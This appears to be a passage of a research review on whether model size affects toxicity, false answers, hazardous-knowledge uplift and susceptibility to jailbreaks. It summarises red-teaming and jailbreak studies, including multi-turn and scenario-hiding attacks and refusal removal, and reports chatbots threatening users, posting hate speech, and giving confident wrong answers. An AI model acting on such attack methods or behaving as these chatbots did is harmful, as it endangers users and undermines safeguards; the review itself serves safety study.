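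Further training made at least as clear a difference as size. Base models had an average toxicity of 0.281, and models further trained to follow instructions or human preferences scored lower (Cohen's d of about 0.4). Size had no consistent effect among these further-trained models. As Meta's Llama 2-Chat grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, its toxicity fell and then rose, while Tulu 2's rose and then fell. These differences were all small enough that errors in the toxicity scorer could affect them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat averaged 0.088, while the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which has no safety training, averaged 0.328.

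Testing models with toxic prompts is still useful despite safety training. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these prompts still led to toxic text with high probability, though much less so in models that developers had explicitly fine-tuned against it.

### Small models that do less

A small model can look safer because it writes less. Jain and colleagues found that the 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ was the least toxic of the multilingual models they compared. Its completions were often poor and averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5, so it had fewer chances to write anything offensive.

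The same problem affects a newer measurement. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested whether models write code containing scam website addresses when given innocent-looking programming requests. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model did so in 34.86% of its answers, while the higher rate of the two larger models (12 and 27 billion parameters) was 41.61%. But the smallest model also wrote shorter programs, and only 1,160 of its 1,377 answers contained any web address, compared with 1,269 and 1,232 for the larger two. Among answers with an address, the smallest model's rate was about 41%, and the higher rate of the larger two was at least 45%. The remaining gap is roughly 4 to 5 points, and some of it may still be due to the smallest model's weaker programming.

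### Popular misconceptions

Size seemed to have a clearer effect on false answers. A model can get a question wrong because it has not learned enough, as with long multiplication, and a larger model should make fewer such mistakes. It can also be wrong because it has learned to repeat false claims that people commonly write. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called these answers "imitative falsehoods" in *TruthfulQA* and predicted that larger models would produce more of them.

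Their test has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you can't see anything in it, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Human graders counted an answer as true if it stated nothing false, so "no comment" counted as true. They separately recorded whether each answer was informative. The last column shows answers that were informative but false, calculated by subtracting the true informative answers from all the informative ones.

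| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

The largest model gave many more false answers than the smallest. However, the smallest model's advantage came from answers that were true but uninformative, and it gave the fewest answers that were both true and informative.

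The choice of questions may have exaggerated the trend. Lin and colleagues had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowered that model's score in particular. On the 380 questions they had not filtered, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.378 for the smallest model, 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 0.284 for the largest. The largest model was still less truthful than the smallest, but slightly more truthful than the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The decline also appeared in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which they had not used to choose questions. When they changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions was not the main cause of the decline.

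The prompt affected truthfulness more than model size did. The largest GPT-3 was truthful on 58.1% of questions with a prompt that encouraged true answers and on 12.5% with one that encouraged false answers. The first prompt raised the share of answers that were both true and informative only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so it worked mostly by making the model less forthcoming.

Within months, other models showed the opposite trend. In a multiple-choice version of the test, where guessing would score 22.6%, *Scaling Language Models* reports 21.7% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 29.5% for the larger Gopher. With ten worked examples, Gopher scored 43.7%. Its developers had not trained it specifically to be truthful, and they suspect better training data explains the result.

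Anthropic's result separates the effect of training from that of size more clearly. Its base model, like GPT-3, became less accurate with size, but accuracy rose at the largest sizes after Anthropic trained the model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honest answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, also improved with size, though slowly. Lin and colleagues calculated that at the same rate, a model with 10^20 parameters would reach only 48% accuracy, compared with 95% for a human, so adding parameters seems an impractical way to close the gap.

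The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find other tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) described the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. One task is to write a well-known saying with a different ending, and larger models are more likely to write the familiar ending anyway. This error is a direct result of memorisation, since a model that has never learned the saying can't make it. But Wei, Kim and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM and found that performance kept falling as models grew on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, it fell at first and then recovered.

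### Wrong answers instead of no answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They graded each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant, a category that included refusals and replies that wandered off the question. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

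A larger model can be more accurate and still give more wrong answers. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a small model gets 20 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a large one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Among the questions it fails to answer correctly, the large model gives a wrong answer 35 times out of 40, compared with 30 out of 80 for the small model. A user who relies on the model to avoid questions it can't answer correctly is therefore worse off with the large one. Zhou and colleagues also found that people checking models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

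The newer models in the study usually had both more parameters and more training in following instructions, so the drop in avoidance can't be attributed to size alone. Later results suggest training is the more important factor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of OpenAI's smaller models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The two models had similar accuracy, but the newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers.

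Among models that rarely decline to answer, smaller ones are less reliable. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports hallucination rates of 48% for o4-mini and 33% for the larger o3 on questions about public figures. OpenAI explains that smaller models know less about the world and so make up more. Yet o3's rate was about double the 16% of its predecessor, o1, because o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. Size affects how much a model knows, but developers can do a lot to change how it responds when it doesn't know the answer.

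### Public failures

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters trained largely on scientific papers, and withdrew its public demo after three days. Users had shown that it would write authoritative-sounding articles full of invented facts and references. Meta had warned on the site that language models can make things up, and it gave no specific technical reason for pausing the demo. A smaller model would probably have been wrong more often, because in Meta's tests the larger versions of Galactica were better at naming the right paper to cite. But it might also have fooled fewer people, because its writing would have been less convincing.

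Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. It also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The company responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges.

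Size is a more plausible contributor here, because larger models in the Gopher study matched the tone of their prompts more closely. But that effect levelled off near 7 billion parameters, and a much smaller model would have made a poor search assistant. A chatbot also doesn't need billions of parameters to fail like this. Microsoft withdrew its hateful chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, years before models of that size existed.

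Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is the strongest case against size as the cause. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, which was active for about 16 hours. The change told Grok not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which made it echo extremist users. xAI said the underlying language model was not responsible, and it removed the instructions but kept the model. If xAI is right, the same parameters produced acceptable replies before the change and hateful ones after it. A smaller model might have followed the same instructions less reliably, but Pythia's results suggest that a few billion parameters are enough to imitate toxic text about as well as a model several times larger.

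## Do larger models give more dangerous help when their safeguards fail?

A small model can write a post as toxic as a large model's, but size matters more for technical help, because wrong instructions usually don't work. Larger models answer more questions about hazardous subjects correctly, and they keep this knowledge when someone removes their safety training. The evidence that their harmful outputs are worse in general is weaker, and the damage also depends on what people could already find elsewhere.

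### The safety gap

A model that refuses every question about nerve agents looks harmless in a test, whether or not it could have answered them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore tested models with and without their safeguards. They call the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions the safety gap:

Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

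Safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. To measure compliance, the researchers used 1,111 openly dangerous questions and an automated grader that judged whether a model had answered or refused. They used two sets of questions because publishing dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be a security risk.

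Researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests before the safeguards were removed, and with up to 95% afterwards. Effective dangerous capability, which is accuracy multiplied by the compliance rate, would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest at 95% compliance. With safeguards in place, it was below 0.05 for every size except one unusually compliant 70-billion-parameter model, so testing only the released versions would have revealed little of this difference.

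FAR.AI's article on the same project, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, reports a similar pattern for chemistry. Accuracy on hazardous chemistry questions rose with model size from 1 to 405 billion parameters. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance increased most in the larger models. The safety gap also widened with size in the Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

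The Llama models came from several releases, so they differed in more than size. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives biology scores for three models from a single release, Llama 3.1. The model with 8 billion parameters got 69.5% right, the one with 70 billion 79.2% and the one with 405 billion 82.8%. Accuracy still rose with size, but the gain per tenfold increase in parameters fell from about 10 percentage points between the two smaller models to about 5 between the two larger ones.

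### What multiple-choice accuracy measures

With four options per question, a model that guesses at random gets 25% right. Correcting for this suggests that the smallest Llama model could answer about 40% of the biology questions without guessing and the largest about 80%, so the raw scores understate the relative difference. Guessing also distorts the safety gap formula, because a model that guesses every answer and complies with every request would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.25.

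Recognising a correct answer is also easier than producing one, and real projects require many correct answers in a row. If a procedure has ten steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 85% of the time will complete it about 20% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a model that gets each step right 55% of the time. A modest difference in test accuracy could therefore become a large difference in practice. However, the calculation assumes nobody corrects the errors, and a WMDP score does not measure success at any step of a real procedure.

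Scores can also be too high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that models may do well on questions that resemble their training data, and recommends checking whether scores fall sharply when models can't use shortcuts. Since larger models memorise more, this could exaggerate the effect of size. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones on the same subjects.

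### Scoring 80,000 harmful outputs

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models in 13 families, in 15 categories that include fraud, hate, weapons and cybercrime. It analysed only what models produce when their safeguards fail, so its results can't show whether larger models fail more often.

They gave each model a harmfulness score:

Harmfulness = 0.5 × automated harm score + 0.5 × win rate

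The automated harm score is a rating from 0 to 1 by a grader called StrongREJECT. For the win rate, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared ten of a model's outputs in each category with outputs from three other models and chose the more harmful ones. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.41).

The diversity score is the average of three measures, each rescaled from 0 to 1: how much the wording varies, how different the outputs are in meaning, and what share of the topics found in the collection a model covers. A model that writes the same phishing email a hundred times would score low even if the email was convincing.

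Ma and colleagues compared both scores with each model's position on LMArena, a ranking based on which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Diversity had a correlation of 0.55 with this ranking (p = 0.018), meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real relationship. The correlation for harmfulness was 0.35 (p = 0.149), which is not statistically significant. Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that both harmfulness and diversity grow with capability. The harmfulness result is compatible with that claim but does not establish it.

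The p-values match a sample of about 18 models, not 23, perhaps because some models had no LMArena score. With 18 models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.14 to 0.70 for the harmfulness correlation and about 0.11 to 0.81 for the diversity correlation. Ma and colleagues suggest that safety training may limit the severity of harmful outputs more than their range. But the two intervals overlap so much that the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

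LMArena also measures how much people like a chatbot's answers, not its size. Ma and colleagues compared five Qwen 3.5 models to get evidence about size. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Harmfulness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 0.40 | 0.44 |
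| 27 billion | 27 billion | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The three largest models have clearly higher harmfulness scores than the two smallest, but the scores fall slightly between 4 and 9 billion parameters, jump at 27 billion and then level off. Ma and colleagues think harmfulness may depend more on the number of parameters a model uses per token than on its total size. That fits the high score of the 27-billion-parameter model, but the model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token scores far higher than the one that uses 9 billion. Diversity follows total size more closely than harmfulness does. Five models from one family are too few to settle either point.

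Harmfulness varied more between categories than between models. Overall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across models, while Grok 4.1 Fast's scores ranged from at most 0.35 on copyright to at least 0.87 on helping people jailbreak other models. A model's overall score can therefore obscure the categories in which the model is most dangerous.

The diversity scores also don't show everything a model could produce. In one category of hate speech, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced few new topics after about 3,000 outputs. The researchers then gave it 100 topics it had not covered, and it produced harmful text on all of them.

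Neither grader can check whether instructions would work. A capable model that writes fluent and detailed but useless instructions might score higher than a weaker model that gives a short, correct answer. This matters much more for weapons or malware than for hate speech, which can hurt people without being accurate.

### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

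Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after a jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Researchers cannot safely check answers to most harmful requests, so they made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions and then tested eight types of jailbreak. They measured accuracy only on questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not affect the result. The most damaging jailbreak reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of school mathematics questions right, so a 91% loss would leave it getting about 8% right.

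Other jailbreaks had almost no effect on accuracy. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how accurate its answers were. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but the accuracy of those answers fell by as much as 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that most jailbreaks caused a similarly high loss of accuracy in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

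A later study of stronger models found the opposite. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of biology and general science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, when set to reason for as long as possible before answering, lost 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak reduced its accuracy by only 2%. Even after an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 in this setting was more accurate on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 was without one.

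Because the tax is smaller for strong models, it widens the gap between them and weak models. Suppose a weak model normally gets 60% of questions right and a strong one gets 90%. With the average losses that Zhu and colleagues measured, the weak model would fall to about 40% and the strong one to about 83%, widening the gap from 30 points to about 43.

The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and mostly different jailbreaks. They also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, which tends to reduce the measured tax. They found that weaker models often failed to understand the altered question at all, a problem that may shrink with general capability rather than with size. They do not give the models' sizes, and the result for Opus 4.6 also depends on extra computation when the model is run.

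The loss also depended on the task. Averaged across models, it was 12.0% on the WMDP biology questions, which mostly test recall, and 21.8% on a set of science questions that require more reasoning. In a preliminary test of a longer task that Opus 4.6 carried out itself, jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. A strong model that has been jailbroken may therefore perform almost as well as usual when asked for a single fact, but much worse when asked to carry out a whole project. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested only harmless questions and one family of models, but they still recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax as a safety measure.

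### Marginal uplift

Even an accurate answer adds little danger if anyone could have found it with a search engine. Marginal uplift is the improvement over what a person could already do:

Marginal uplift = success with the model − success with the best alternative

How much a larger model adds depends heavily on which smaller model people could use instead. On the biology questions, Llama 3.1 405B scores 13.3 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version, but only 3.6 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter version. If the 70-billion-parameter model is already available to download, the largest model adds little by this measure.

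*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this reasoning to open-weight models. It recommends comparing an open release with both existing technology and a more restricted release of the same model. The second comparison has to allow for weaknesses in the restricted model's safeguards, because a model kept on a company's servers is not automatically safe. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the first paper's framework also involves specifying the threat, examining existing defences, estimating how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and stating assumptions. When its creators applied it to earlier research, they often found the evidence of added risk lacking.

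Uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes early studies in which people using 2023 chatbots found information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people using only the internet. Two trials of 2025 models had very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had just 57 participants, and they knew whether they had access to the models. The models often did better alone than the novices did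 with them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled results suggest they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing how to do the work mattered as much as written advice.

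These trials do not show how uplift changes with size, because neither compared people using small models with people using large ones. Developers have since judged some newer models more dangerous. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because of evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping experts develop new biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessments do not separate the effect of size from that of other improvements.

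OpenAI used marginal uplift to help decide whether to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company removed the model's refusals without reducing its general capabilities, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In outside biology tests, this version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. It did about as well as OpenAI's o3 in those tests, but worse than o3 in most of OpenAI's own tests.

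The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little biological risk. They had not given the other open-weight models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstated the added risk. But OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and a small addition to risk is easier to justify when competitors have already released similar models.

If every developer reasons this way, small increases can add up. Five releases that each score 4 points higher than the last would raise the best available score by 20 points. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. The baseline can also rise quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous capability that only a closed model has today may soon be available without safeguards.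 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. Developers could measure the accumulated risk by comparing each new model with both the latest competitor and a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone.

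## Are larger models easier to talk into harmful answers?

Researchers have measured how often safety training fails to prevent harmful answers in models of different sizes, and their results conflict. In some families, larger models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably, but they can also follow jailbreaks that are too complicated for smaller models. Two models of the same size can differ more than a small and a large model from one family, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how easily someone can get a harmful answer from a model.

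### Three sizes of model and 38,961 attempts

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and asked them to make Anthropic's chatbots say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts, mostly conversations of one to four exchanges, without knowing which model they were talking to.

The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions. The first was a base model given one example conversation to make it behave like a chatbot. The second was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third wrote 16 replies each time and offered only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The scoring model had learned from people's choices about which of two replies was more harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from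 human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model's parameters so that its replies earn higher scores, in this case from the same scoring model.

The crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings no version became clearly easier or harder to break as it grew. The researchers also ran the scoring model on the chatbot's replies and recorded the worst score in each conversation. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to break with size, while the other three versions showed no trend.

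The second result is better known, but it is weaker than it looks. RLHF had trained those models to do well on the same kind of score, so part of the improvement may come from larger models being better at learning what earns a high score. Each RLHF model had also learned from a scoring model of its own size, so the largest model had the largest scoring model. The human ratings are not very reliable either. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, agreement between them and the original attacker was only 0.32 out of 1. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

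The choice of safeguard had a clearer effect than size. The version that picked from 16 replies was the hardest to break overall, though mostly because it gave evasive answers. The 14 good examples made almost no difference, although the same team had earlier found that they reduced toxicity on a fixed set of prompts. People who adapt to a model's replies can find failures that don't show up in a fixed test.

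### Attacks on classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers, which label text instead of writing it. An attack succeeds if it changes the label, so measuring success mostly doesn't require human or automated judgement. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

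The classifiers had six tasks. Two were ordinary, spotting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Two used people's preferences between chatbot replies, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The last two were simple comparisons, such as checking whether two passwords match. An automated attack added a short string of tokens to each text and searched for a string that would produce the wrong label.

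Attack success rate = labels the attack changes from right to wrong ÷ labels that were right before the attack

Leaving out texts that the model had already got wrong prevents a lack of ability from looking like a lack of resistance.

Larger models were harder to attack on only some tasks. On film reviews, the strongest search method succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed, with smaller differences between sizes. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of Qwen2.5 sizes, and suspect that the family's huge training dataset, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

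None of these classifiers had safety training. The researchers also ran the attack on Qwen2.5 chat models, which did, and used GPT-4o to judge whether they had answered harmful questions. Among the chat models, each increase in size made the model harder to break. The smallest refused only about 56% of the harmful questions before any attack, compared with 98% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The attack success rate excludes questions that a model answered without being attacked, so it understates how much safer the largest model was when someone simply asked a harmful question.

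### How larger models learn a defence

Developers can make a model more robust with adversarial training, which means attacking the model and then training it to resist those attacks. In each round, Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacks against the current version of a classifier, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size.

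Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and therefore fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. But they used more computing power overall, because each training step involves more parameters. A developer would therefore be better off with a large model if good examples of attacks are scarce, and a small one if computing power is. Larger models that started out more robust remained so, but training did not widen the gap.

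Real attackers will also try things that the training didn't cover. When the researchers moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of the resistance they had gained from training, and smaller ones kept less. When they made a bigger change by moving the string to the beginning, no model of any size resisted it reliably. The researchers suggest that still larger models might cope with bigger changes, but they have not shown this.

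### When both sides spend more

More computing power also helps the attacker, who can search for longer. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the length of the search, both before and after adversarial training. They then asked how much more an attacker must spend to keep the same success rate when the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales the relationship was roughly a straight line, which corresponds to this formula:

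Attacker's computation = c × (defender's computation)^s

The slope s was below 1 at every model size tested, so the attacker could keep up without increasing spending by as large a factor as the defender. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need to spend only twice as much when the defender spent four times as much on training. If both sides doubled their spending, attacks would succeed more often.

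However, larger models took more compute to attack after the same amount of defensive training. If this trend continued as models grew, defence would eventually require less compute than attack. The clearest version of this result comes from spam classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and an attacker aiming for a 2% success rate. Extending it to chatbots many times larger is a guess. The researchers also tested only one kind of defence, and think more efficient training methods might favour the defender.

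The comparison doesn't account for the fact that the defender trained once to protect all the texts, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for each one. It also leaves out universal jailbreaks, which would let an attacker use the result of one search for many requests.

### Newer results that seem to conflict

Later studies of chatbots have had conflicting results. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, first directly and then with 11 kinds of jailbreak. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave seven models 250 prompts each. Some prompts were direct requests, and others were fictional or disguised.

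Two other teams compared sizes within model families. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated 1,768 new safety prompts so that models couldn't do well just by having seen a published test during training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, used each model's internals to search for attacks tailored to it.

Two of the results in the table are rank correlations, where a positive value means that larger models tended to give in more often.

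| Study | Models | Attempts | Grader | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2.7 to 52 billion, four versions | 38,961 by people | Attackers' own ratings | No clear trend |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Same | Same | Scoring model | RLHF models harder to break with size, others flat |
| Howe and colleagues | Qwen2.5 chat models, 0.5 to 14 billion | Automated attack on harmful questions | GPT-4o | Harder to break with size |
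| Wang and colleagues | 59 models, 135 million to 5 billion | 70 questions, asked directly and with 11 jailbreaks | Classifier based on Llama 2 13B | Correlation of 0.11, not significant |
| Niloy and Rahaman | Seven models, 3 to 14 billion | 250 prompts per model | Phi-4 14B | Correlation of −0.64, not significant |
| Deniz and colleagues | Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 1,768 prompts | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Unsafe answers: 6.2%, 8.6%, 15.6%, 14.5% |
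| Deniz and colleagues | Qwen 3.5, 4 to 122 billion | Same | Same | Unsafe answers: 0.9% to 1.4%, no clear trend |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma | Attacks tailored to each model | Automated | Highest success at 14, 9 and 12 billion respectively |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because a tailored attack will succeed more often than a generic prompt against the same model. The effect of model size also changes direction between rows, for several reasons.

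### Jailbreaks that small models can't follow

Jailbreaks are often complicated, and a model has to understand the request before it can comply. Wang and colleagues found that some small models resisted jailbreaks only because they lost track of the request. The two MobiLlama models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, answered 53% and 64% of harmful questions when asked directly, but only 1% and 9% when an attacker approached the same questions gradually over several turns. The researchers also found that the model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the replies least relevant to the attacker's goal.

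This "resistance" disappears as models become more capable. In the SmolLM2 family, one attack that hides the request inside an elaborate scenario never worked on the model with 135 million parameters, but it worked 34% of the time at 360 million and 61% at 1.7 billion. Across all 59 models, the correlation between size and success was 0.44 for this attack and 0.50 for a similar one, both statistically significant. The average over all 12 kinds of attempt does not show this pattern because size made no such difference to most of the others.

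Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models for comparison. The table shows success rates for direct questions and for the two complex attacks.

| Model | Direct question | First complex attack | Second complex attack | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 Chat, 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| StableLM 2 Chat, 12 billion | 18.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
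| Qwen3, 4 billion | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

The larger StableLM model is much safer than the smaller one when someone simply asks for harmful content, but more vulnerable to both complex attacks. The largest Qwen3 model resists one complex attack well and almost always fails against the other, although its average is nearly the same as that of the 4-billion-parameter model. Each figure is based on only 70 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are much larger than that.

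Larger models were not always better at refusing harmful questions asked directly. In the Llama 3.2 family, the 1-billion-parameter model answered 21% of them and the 3-billion-parameter model answered 27%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity affects both how well it parses a complex attack and how well it recognises malicious intent. This could explain the peaks they found in *JailBound*, if mid-sized models can follow an attack but are worse than the largest ones at recognising its purpose. They did not test this explanation, and they warn against reading the peaks as a threshold at any particular size.

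When a small model, such as one on a phone, is too weak to follow a jailbreak, that still gives some protection against harmful outputs. Even when attacks on very small models succeeded, the answers were often repetitive and vague. But this protection lasts only while the model is too weak to be very useful, so a developer will lose it as the model improves.

### Safety training that differs from model to model

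Companies don't give every model the same safety training, so a comparison between sizes can reflect differences in training rather than size. The clearest evidence of this comes from models of the same size. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, and the average attack success rate ranged from 26% to 59%. In *JailBound*, tailored attacks succeeded 50% of the time against Mistral 7B and 75% against OpenChat 3.5 7B.

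Extra training can even make a model less safe. Jailbreaks and direct questions succeeded 42% of the time on average against a version of MiniCPM with 2 billion parameters that was trained on example answers. The average rose to 61% for another version, which its developers trained further on pairs of better and worse answers. That method can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but only if the pairs reward refusal. If they mostly reward helpfulness, the model may learn to help with harmful requests too.

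Among Wang and colleagues' 59 models, those trained on more tokens tended to answer fewer harmful questions when asked directly (a correlation of −0.49). This pattern did not hold for the gradual, multi-turn attack. The models also differed in many other ways, so the extra text may not be what made them safer. For example, developers who can afford to train on trillions of tokens may also take more care over safety.

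Deniz and colleagues found that the pattern can vary widely between developers. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as the 1-billion-parameter one. In examples the researchers read from a separate set of attacks, the larger model tended to open with a warning and then supply the harmful content anyway. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave unsafe answers between 0.9% and 1.4% of the time across a thirtyfold increase in size, from 4 to 122 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone doesn't make models give in.

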